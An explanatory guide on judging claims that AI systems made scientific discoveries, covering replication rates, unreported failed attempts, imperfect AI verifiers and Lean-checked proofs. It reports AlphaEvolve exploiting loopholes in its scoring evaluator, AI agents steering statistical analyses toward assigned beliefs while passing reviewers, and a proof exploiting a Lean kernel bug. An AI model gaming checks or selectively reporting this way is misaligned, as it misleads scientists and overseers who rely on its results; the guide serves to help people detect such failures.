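# How to Evaluate Claims That AI Systems Have Made Scientific Discoveries

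## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to have made a discovery?

Scientists have used computers to search for new results since the 1960s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It also describes Adam, a laboratory robot that King's own group built in the 2000s to study yeast genetics, as the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. Most of today's systems are built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers connect these models to tools for searching the literature, writing code and running it. As of December 2026, such systems have proved major open theorems, so AI systems can make discoveries. It is much less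 clear how often they do so, in which fields, with how much human help and at what cost. Much of the evidence on those points comes from the people who built or ran the system.

A discovery claim is a public statement that an AI system produced a result that is correct, new and significant, and that the system did the essential work. Some claims concern a model that answered a single question, and others concern an AI scientist system, which is software that uses AI models to carry out several stages of research, from hypothesis to written paper. In King's finer classification, an assistant works under close human direction, an "agentic scientific system" plans and runs research on a computer, and a self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that also interprets its results and revises its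 hypotheses, and does not think a language model qualifies merely by writing a research paper. Readers can therefore learn little from the label in an announcement, because two products with the same label can differ in whether any of the work happened outside a computer.

### The five parts of a discovery claim

A discovery claim has five parts, and each can fail while the other four hold.

1. The result is correct. The proof has no gap, or the compound has the structure and effect that the announcement describes.
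2. The result is new. Nobody had already found it, perhaps under another name or in a neighbouring field.
3. The result matters. Specialists wanted to know the answer, or can build on it.
4. The AI system did the essential work. The people involved did not supply the main idea or repair the decisive step.
5. The success is typical of what the system can do. On similar problems, one could expect similar results.

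Announcements rarely state the last of these outright. Readers assume it, because most of them care less about one theorem or molecule than about what the system will do next.

Researchers who study these systems make similar divisions. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI for open-ended research, treats novelty, importance and validity as separate judgments. A claim can be new to the model and long established in the literature. It can also be missing from the literature because it is wrong, which means that an empty search result is poor evidence of a discovery. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, separates the question of whether an output deserves scientific trust from the question of whether the workflow deserves the claim of autonomy attached to it. An excellent result can come from a system that did little of the work, and a system can work entirely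 alone and produce rubbish. (Whether an AI system can be called a discoverer at all is a further dispute, partly about words.)

Significance is the hardest part to define. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that it is easy to produce a correct new result by chaining a few known facts together until they yield a statement that nobody has bothered to write down. It is harder to find one that other researchers consider interesting, and their judgment depends partly on taste and fashion. The commentary also expressed doubt that an indisputable AI discovery would arrive soon. Developments in mathematics have since made that doubt outdated, but judgments of significance still depend partly on taste.

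Some parts of a discovery claim can hold while another fails, as in this invented case. A company announces that its model has proved a conjecture about networks that had been open for thirty years. A computer has checked every step of the proof. Specialists have searched for an earlier proof and found none, and two research groups had been waiting for the answer. The prompt contained only the statement of the conjecture, and nobody helped the model. Four parts of the claim hold. However, the company had given the model 900 open conjectures of about the same difficulty, and this was the only one it proved. The theorem is still true and mathematicians can use it, but anyone who concluded that the model can now settle thirty-year-old conjectures on request would be badly mistaken. The denominator is the number of problems, runs or candidates tried, including failures. Here it is 900, and checking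 the proof would not reveal it.

### What the replication crisis taught

Researchers in psychology and medicine faced this difficulty well before AI researchers did. From about 2010, researchers in several fields found that many published findings did not reappear when somebody repeated the study, a problem that became known as the replication crisis. Explanations for it focus less on fraud than on what researchers and journals choose to report.

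Most of the findings in question rest on a significance test. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and by convention calls the result significant when that value is below 0.05. If there is no real effect, a single, properly run test will still come out significant about one time in twenty. Publication bias, the preference of journals and authors for positive results, leaves the other nineteen unpublished. It is one form of selective reporting, which means publishing favourable attempts or analyses and leaving out the rest.

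The same thing can happen inside a single study. P-hacking means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting those that reach significance. Suppose a researcher plans a test that would count an effect in either direction, gets a p-value of 0.08, and switches to a test that counts only the direction observed. The p-value drops to 0.04, and the result now counts as significant. A researcher who is always ready to make that switch doubles the rate of false alarms from 5% to 10%. Often the researcher doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but makes a series of reasonable choices, each influenced by how the data look so far. Statisticians call this a "garden of forking paths". A related habit, known as HARKing, is to invent a hypothesis after the results are known and then present it as a prediction. This makes a pattern that the data happened to contain look like a test that the theory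 passed.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known measurement of how often published findings replicate. The 270 collaborators repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to review each protocol, registered the protocols publicly and reported every outcome. Ninety-seven of the original studies had claimed a positive result. If all the original effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 of their replications should have been significant, given the replications' sample sizes. Only 35 were, or 36%. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. The strength of the original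 evidence predicted replication better than the teams' experience and expertise did, which is a reason not to believe a discovery claim just because of the reputation of the laboratory behind it.

A failed replication does not prove the original study wrong, since the second study can miss a real effect or differ from the first in an important way. The figure also depends on how replication is judged. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. When the collaboration pooled each original with its replication, 68% of the combined results were still significant, but that calculation assumes that the originals were free of bias, which is in doubt.

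Reformers responded by moving decisions to before anyone knows the outcome. Preregistration is a public, dated record of the question, method and success criterion that researchers make before they run the study. For a registered report, researchers also send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan.

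Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, used registered reports to estimate how distorted the ordinary literature is. They compared the 71 registered reports available in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Simple arithmetic shows why 96% is the odd number of the two. Suppose that half of all tested hypotheses are true, and that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time (its statistical power) and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. Then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%, of results should be positive. To reach 96% without selection, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to detect it. Yet psychology was notorious for low power,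 as Scheel observes in *Positive result rates in psychology*, so a rate of 96% is plausible only if negative results go missing. Some of the gap may also arise because researchers choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, which the comparison cannot rule out.

### The newest replication results

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises work by 865 researchers on claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and distinguishes three checks that people often confuse.

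To test reproducibility, researchers run the same analysis on the same data. SCORE researchers could obtain data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers and got approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same result for 54%. For papers with shared data and code, the approximate figure rose to 91%. To test robustness, researchers run other reasonable analyses on the same data. At least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, although only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original estimate.

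Testing replicability means asking the same question of new data. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria for success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion either way.

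Replication rates are also low in laboratory biology. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, enlisted 56 laboratories to repeat experiments that used three common methods. For the 45 experiments with valid replications, success rates ranged from 20% to 44%, depending on which of five preset criteria was applied. A committee threw out 53 of the 143 attempts, and the coordinators recorded departures from the protocol in 95% of them. Some of the remaining replications also had less statistical power than planned, so noisy measurements partly explain the low rates.

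A decade of reform has not removed the simpler problems either. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that one leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The problems arose mostly in the steps before the final analysis, such as cleaning the data and deciding what to exclude, which papers tend to describe briefly.

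These figures are the proper baseline for AI. If half of an AI system's findings in social science replicated, the system would be about as reliable as the human literature, and it would be unfair to hold it to a higher standard. Mathematics is different because a valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts preceded it, though reporting only the successes still distorts estimates of the prover's ability.

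### Why AI changes the scale

Deliberate p-hacking used to take a human research team days. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much effort this takes with AI agents (models that write and run their own analysis code). They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short statement of belief on one side and another 20 the opposite belief. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report.

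The reports tended to match the agents' beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two camps of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study of 42 teams. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The two camps had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report.

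Reviewers were unlikely to notice this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 160 would cost less than $300. The agents were given explicit beliefs, which exaggerates what a neutral user would see, but a user who wants a particular answer can just as easily give an agent a belief that favors it.

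*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration should extend to studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects, because when an extra run costs almost nothing, searching through set-ups becomes routine and leaves little trace. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) distinguishes software from much of empirical science. Code that is easy to produce is mostly a gain for software, because every version has to run and pass its tests. In much of empirical science the real test is a new experiment, and agents that only speed up the analysis can produce many plausible positive results that no new experiment has tested.

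AI reduces the work needed for p-hacking, but it also reduces the work needed to check published claims, provided that somebody has the data and a reason to check. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes agents that reproduced the main estimates of 324 finance papers and then counted how many alternative analyses supported each paper's claim. To prevent selective choice of alternatives, one agent fixed the full set before any agent estimated one of them, and no agent could read other people's critiques of the paper. Few human teams would have the resources to do this for 324 papers.

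Large language models have worsened another old problem in machine learning, leakage, which occurs when the answer, or a large part of it, reaches the system through training data, search, prompts or test data. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an older essay, compares leakage to teaching to the test and counts about 650 affected papers in 30 fields. One line of research in political science appeared to predict the outbreak of civil war with well over 90% accuracy, but the accuracy came from leakage. In such cases an outsider with the data and the code could find the fault. A large language model, however, is trained on a considerable part of what scientists have ever put online, and its developer rarely publishes the training data. An outsider who suspects that a "new" result was already in an obscure thesis can search for the thesis, but usually cannot find out whether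 the model was trained on it.

Who makes the claim also matters. When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists credited them with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". He was describing products that his company had just put on sale. Academics also have motives for overstatement, since journals and employers reward novelty, and *AI Snake Oil* blames researchers as well as companies for the hype. But the psychologists whose work the Open Science Collaboration repeated were not selling it, and anyone with a laboratory and some volunteers could repeat the experiments. A company that announces an AI discovery often controls the model, the training data and the run log, which is the full record of prompts, outputs, code and decisions behind the result. The claim may still be true, and outsiders can often test the result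 themselves, but they have to rely on what the company chooses to release to learn the denominator and the amount of human help.

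## What does a success show when the failed attempts are not reported?

A reader who learns only of a success cannot tell whether it took one attempt or ten thousand. How much the number of attempts matters depends on the kind of result.

### At least one success in many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

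1 − (1 − p)^N

In statistics, a success can be a false alarm. Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses at the 5% significance level, and none of them describes a real effect. The chance that all 100 tests come out negative is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one false finding appears 99.4% of the time. On average there will be five. With only 14 tests, a false finding is already more likely than not.

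The simplest remedy, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the chance of any false finding falls to just under 5%. Readers can make this correction themselves, but only if they know N. The AI agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues each fitted 100 models and reported one, and a reader who saw only that one would have no reason to correct anything. (Models fitted to the same data tend to give similar answers, so the risk of a false alarm there is lower than 99.4%, though still well above 5%.)

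The same formula applies to proofs. Suppose a system can prove one in 500 conjectures of a certain kind. If its developer gives it 500, it has a 63% chance of proving at least one, and with 2,000 the chance is 98%. A valid proof remains valid despite this selection, as in the invented case of the 900 conjectures, whereas a statistical finding can be false because of it. For a proof, selection distorts only the reader's estimate of how often the system succeeds and what each success costs.

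The assumption of independence can fail when a developer runs the same model on the same problem many times. Suppose a model can solve one problem in ten, with a 50% chance of success per run, and cannot solve the other nine. Its average success rate is 5% per run. With p = 0.05 and N = 10, the formula suggests that ten runs per problem would solve 40% of the problems. In fact they would solve about 10%, because more runs do not help with problems the model cannot solve. A denominator is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports the number of problems and the number of runs per problem separately.

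### What an imperfect checker lets through

A developer with many possible proofs still has to find the valid ones. Language models write candidate answers much faster than specialists can read them, so developers often use another AI model to filter the answers.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are correct. A checker passes all 10 correct candidates and 5% of the 990 wrong ones, or about 50. Only 10 of the roughly 60 accepted candidates, or about 17%, are correct, even though the checker rejected 95% of the wrong ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease.

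In general, let b be the share of candidates that are correct, s the share of correct candidates that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong candidates that it passes. The share of accepted results that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The table gives this share for a checker that passes every correct candidate (s = 1).

| Correct candidates | Checker passes 5% of wrong ones | Checker passes 1% | Checker passes 0.1% |
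|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A checker that works well on textbook exercises, where perhaps half of the answers are correct, can thus be nearly useless on famous open problems, where almost none are. Retrying makes this worse. If a system makes 20 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrong answer gets through. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the 17% to about 80% if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but two language models trained on much the same text may well share their mistakes.

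Google DeepMind has published counts from a real filter of this kind. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in December 2025 on 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The run used Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, which includes an AI verifier that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these, and 137, or 68.5%, were fundamentally wrong. If each of the 700 runs ended in one answer, the verifier let through at least 22% of the wrong answers.

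The remaining 63 answers were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. For some of the other 50, the problem statement on the website contained a slip or left out a condition Erdős had intended, which made the literal question trivial. For others, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense. Eight of the 13 problems already had a published solution. Aletheia had itself found the earlier solution in five of those cases, and in the other three it had produced its own argument before the human team found an older one. The remaining five answers appeared to be new, but three of them settled only part of a problem.

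| What one counts | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the AI verifier passed | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers, including partial ones | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new answers to a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

A press office could have publicized any of these rows. Feng and colleagues also judged that none of the five new answers would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. They had counted nine new answers before they finished searching the literature and consulted outside experts. The literature search took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

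Feng and colleagues stressed these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They observe that people who argue that AI accelerates science usually cite cases in which it saved time, and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and searches for earlier work. In this study, experts had to go through 212 answers to obtain five new ones. Newer models have solved much harder problems, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

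### Successes announced without a denominator

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The planar unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more: at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model's proof gives arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper about it.

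OpenAI said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Ursula Martin, a mathematician and computer scientist at Oxford, told the New York Times that OpenAI had devoted a great deal of resources to Erdős problems and got lucky with this one. "We are not told about the model's failures," she added, in an exchange reprinted in New Savanna's *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026).

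Mathematicians could build on the result without knowing how many other Erdős problems the model had failed to solve. According to Quanta Magazine, they used related techniques to solve other important problems within days and improved on the model's result within weeks. Martin's word "lucky" fairly describes the search, since OpenAI could not have known in advance which problem the model would solve.

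However, the most useful number for judging the model was missing. OpenAI did publish a success rate, which it measured afterwards by rerunning its models on the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing power. These runs are a fair measure of how reliably a model solves that problem. They provide very little evidence about the rest of the collection, because OpenAI chose the problem for this test after the model had solved it. Suppose the collection held 300 problems, and the model had a 50% chance of solving one of them and no chance of solving the others. Reporting only the solved problem would give a success rate of 50%, but the average across the collection would be one in 600.

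In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It reported that the tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. It did not report how many problems were tried, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on the day of its release. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, later passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions.

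The rumour may be wrong, but it illustrates how leaving out failed attempts distorts a cost estimate. If $2,000 bought ten solutions, each cost $200. If there were also 490 failures at $200 each, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. In general, if every attempt costs c and the success rate is p, the expected cost of a success is c/p, so overstating the success rate fifty-fold understates the cost fifty-fold. Failures cost less than successes if the model gives up early and more if it keeps going until it reaches a limit. For a mathematician deciding whether to spend a grant on such a model, $10,000 is the relevant figure, because nobody can choose in advance to pay only for the attempts that work.

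### What a success rate of 9% means

OpenAI disclosed more about its next large release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on October 6, 2026. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts covered about 9.3% of them.

The next day, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. His claim about the failure rate is too strong, since the 4,000 figure gives at least a rough one, but he has a better case on the procedure. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.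 That rules out the large teams of agents that the company had used on an earlier problem, but a developer can still run one prompt many times and keep the best answer.

If the 4,000 problems were a random sample from a larger population, the success rate in that population would probably lie between 8.4% and 10.2%. Chance therefore adds little uncertainty to the figure. The main uncertainty is about what OpenAI counted as a success and which problems it tried.

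The count includes results that resolved a problem or made substantial progress on it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the company's claims: the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems tried, so "solved 9% of 4,000 open problems" would be a false summary of the release. Partial results are still valuable, and mathematicians routinely publish them. The count also depends on the manuscripts being correct, and only 42% of the results had computer-checked proofs when the paper was written.

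The 372 successes are also not independent of one another. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers (whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day were connected too, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. A reader who treats each result as a separate trial will therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence.

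The choice of problems matters at least as much. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. If it had left out 2,000 that the model had no chance of solving, the same 372 successes would have given a rate of nearly 19%. Adding thousands of obscure questions that nobody had seriously tried to answer could also have raised the rate. Leech and colleagues note that 9% is well below a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two rates are comparable only if the problems were about equally hard.

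There is some evidence that the model solved more than forgotten questions. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs include 90 of the top 500 problems in a ranking of open problems compiled by AI models. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, and the rate may be higher still among the ranked problems that OpenAI tried. An AI-made ranking is a rough guide to what mathematicians care about, and important problems are not always difficult. Still, the figure counts against the suspicion that the successes are concentrated among easy problems.

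Two headline rates of 9% can describe very different achievements. Aletheia also produced technically correct answers to 9% of the 700 Erdős problems, but the rate fell below 1% once experts had removed answers to the wrong question and answers already in the literature. OpenAI's results are far stronger. They include a computer-checked proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. There is no reason to expect the October total to shrink by the same proportion as Aletheia's.

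OpenAI also estimated, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. This average covers only results, so it leaves out the problems on which the model produced none. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the computing comes to about 32 hours for each problem with a reported result and 51 hours for each full solution. Even 51 hours is very little for an open problem. The computing may also have varied widely between results, because OpenAI acknowledged that some, including the one on the zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech takes this to mean that the zeta result needed far more than three hours.

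So the 9% is the share of OpenAI's chosen problems on which one model, mostly with a modest budget, produced something the company considered worth releasing. A mathematician can't use this average over 4,000 other problems to estimate the chance that the model will solve her own open problem, which may be close to zero or close to one. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model failed would help her more, since she could look for problems like hers.

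### What counts as one attempt

When researchers adjust the prompt, add a hint or switch to a stronger model after a failure, they have to decide whether this is a new attempt or a continuation of the old one. The examples so far leave out this difficulty.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Tao, set out to report every problem on which they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, even those they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve suits problems in which the goal is to construct an object that scores well on some measure, such as a dense packing of shapes. A language model writes programs that search for such objects, and a separate evaluator scores what each program finds. The language model then modifies the better programs, and the cycle repeats. Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known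 result on most, improved on it in several, and fell short on others.

That policy makes the paper unusually informative, though the results do not give a simple success rate. Some of the 67 problems already had known solutions, so the most any system could do was match the best result. The researchers also chose mostly problems that they could restate as maximising or minimising a score. The results therefore show how AlphaEvolve performs on problems that suit it, and the researchers doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

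It can be unclear what counts as one attempt, as an experiment with Nikodym sets shows. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians look for the smallest such sets. The researchers first asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a certain two-dimensional case without hints, and it did not come close to the best known size. They then ran the experiment again and told the system what size was possible. It improved at once and eventually reached that size. These runs could be counted as a failure and a success, or as one success with human help. Readers of a paper that described only the second run would have missed the main lesson, which is that a single piece of information made the difference.

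Each run also has its own, much larger denominator. AlphaEvolve may call the language model thousands of times, and a single search program can examine millions of candidate objects. Almost all of them fail, but the failures don't need to be listed, because the evaluator scores each object directly and anyone can recompute the winner's score. The danger is a faulty evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring. In some problems, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at selected points. In the calculation with 1,000 candidates, the checker passed a fixed 5% of wrong answers. That rate is not fixed when a system searches for the highest score, because the search selects for wrong answers that the checker misses, so a longer search can make the winning result less trustworthy.

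Even with exact checking, people can count the same successes in different ways. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that another research group ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into the formal language Lean. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. But some statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine belonged to only seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of those seven.

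Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a success rate that did not depend on what a company chose to announce. They quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. The researchers gave each of five AI models one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300, and accepted only proofs written in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero.

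This 3% is weak evidence that OpenAI's 9% from October was inflated, because Bloom chose hard problems on purpose, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, and OpenAI had used a different, unreleased model. The numbers are also small. A score of 3% on 68 problems means two solutions, and if the 68 are typical of some larger class of hard problems, two solutions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The scores of zero are also inconclusive. When a system fails at all of N problems, statisticians put the upper limit on its success rate at roughly 3/N, which is about 4% here. A model with a 4% success rate would produce about 20 valid proofs from 500 such problems.

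## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

Formal proof removes almost all the errors that an AI checker misses when it reads proofs in ordinary prose, so Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only formal proofs. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, using software called a proof assistant. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean. One reason, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, is Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

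### How Lean checks a proof

Five things go into a formal proof.

1. Definitions. Somebody writes down in Lean what a prime number or a sphere is, using simpler notions that Lean already has.
2. The formal statement. Somebody translates the theorem into code built from those definitions.
3. The proof term. In Lean a proof is a piece of data, called a term, and the statement it proves is its type, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", one writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns the two in reverse order.
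4. The kernel. This small program goes through the term and confirms that every part has the right type. In the example, it confirms that the first item returned really is a proof of Q and the second a proof of P.
5. The axioms. These are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice, and Lean can list every axiom on which a finished proof depends.

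People rarely write proof terms by hand and instead use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that nobody has to trust a tactic, because whatever it produces must still pass the kernel. The same is true of a language model. *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Freer and Subramanian (2026), calls this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. A reader can accept a formal proof without knowing how the model found it or whether its developer is honest.

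A computer-checked proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and the listed axioms. It doesn't establish that the statement matches the original problem, or that the result is new or important.

The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, which was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. In an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they issued a fix one hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against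 accidental errors, but somewhat less well against a system that searches for anything a checker will accept. Anyone who doubts an older proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel.

### When the formal statement is not the intended problem

Translation into formal language is the weaker point. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n is never equal to c^n. The natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed because it checks a statement only for grammar.

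No proof of that false statement would pass. But an AI system that is allowed to either prove or disprove a conjecture could return a correct one-line disproof of the mistranslated "Fermat's Last Theorem". Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are harder to notice. If the translator had excluded zero but written n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be true, and mathematicians have known how to prove it for centuries. Lean would accept a proof, and nothing in its output would indicate that most of the theorem was missing.

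Something similar happened in November 2025, when news spread that Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean on its own. The problem concerns a set of whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

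The answer depends heavily on whether the zeroth power counts. If it does, each base contributes a 1, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order. For any power M on the list, the smaller powers of a base d add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least M − 1, so each number on the list is at most one more than the total of those before it. By Brown's criterion, a known result, every whole number is therefore a sum of numbers from the list. Without the 1s, the totals are too small for this argument to work.

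Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the harder version, which excludes the small powers, in a 1996 paper. Erdős asked the easier one in two little-known problem collections the following year. Bloom made this point in the discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in that form, but compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly. In a comment reprinted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao likewise said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. The same article quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev saying that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute".

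The Lean code correctly stated the conjecture as it appeared on the Erdős problems website, as Harmonic's Boris Alexeev had said he believed. The difference had arisen earlier, between the 1996 paper and the later collections, so no software that compared the code with the website could have found it. Finding it required someone who knew the older paper. On the morning the news spread, before Bloom had commented, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in the same discussion for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement, and for a check that the literature did not already contain a solution. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, but a reader still needs both checks.

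### Safeguards against a misleading pass

A file of Lean code can mislead in cruder ways. Its author can add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step, or use Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both appear in the list of axioms the proof depends on. An axiom audit catches them within seconds by checking that list and rejecting anything beyond the standard three. Malicious code can go further and change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement.

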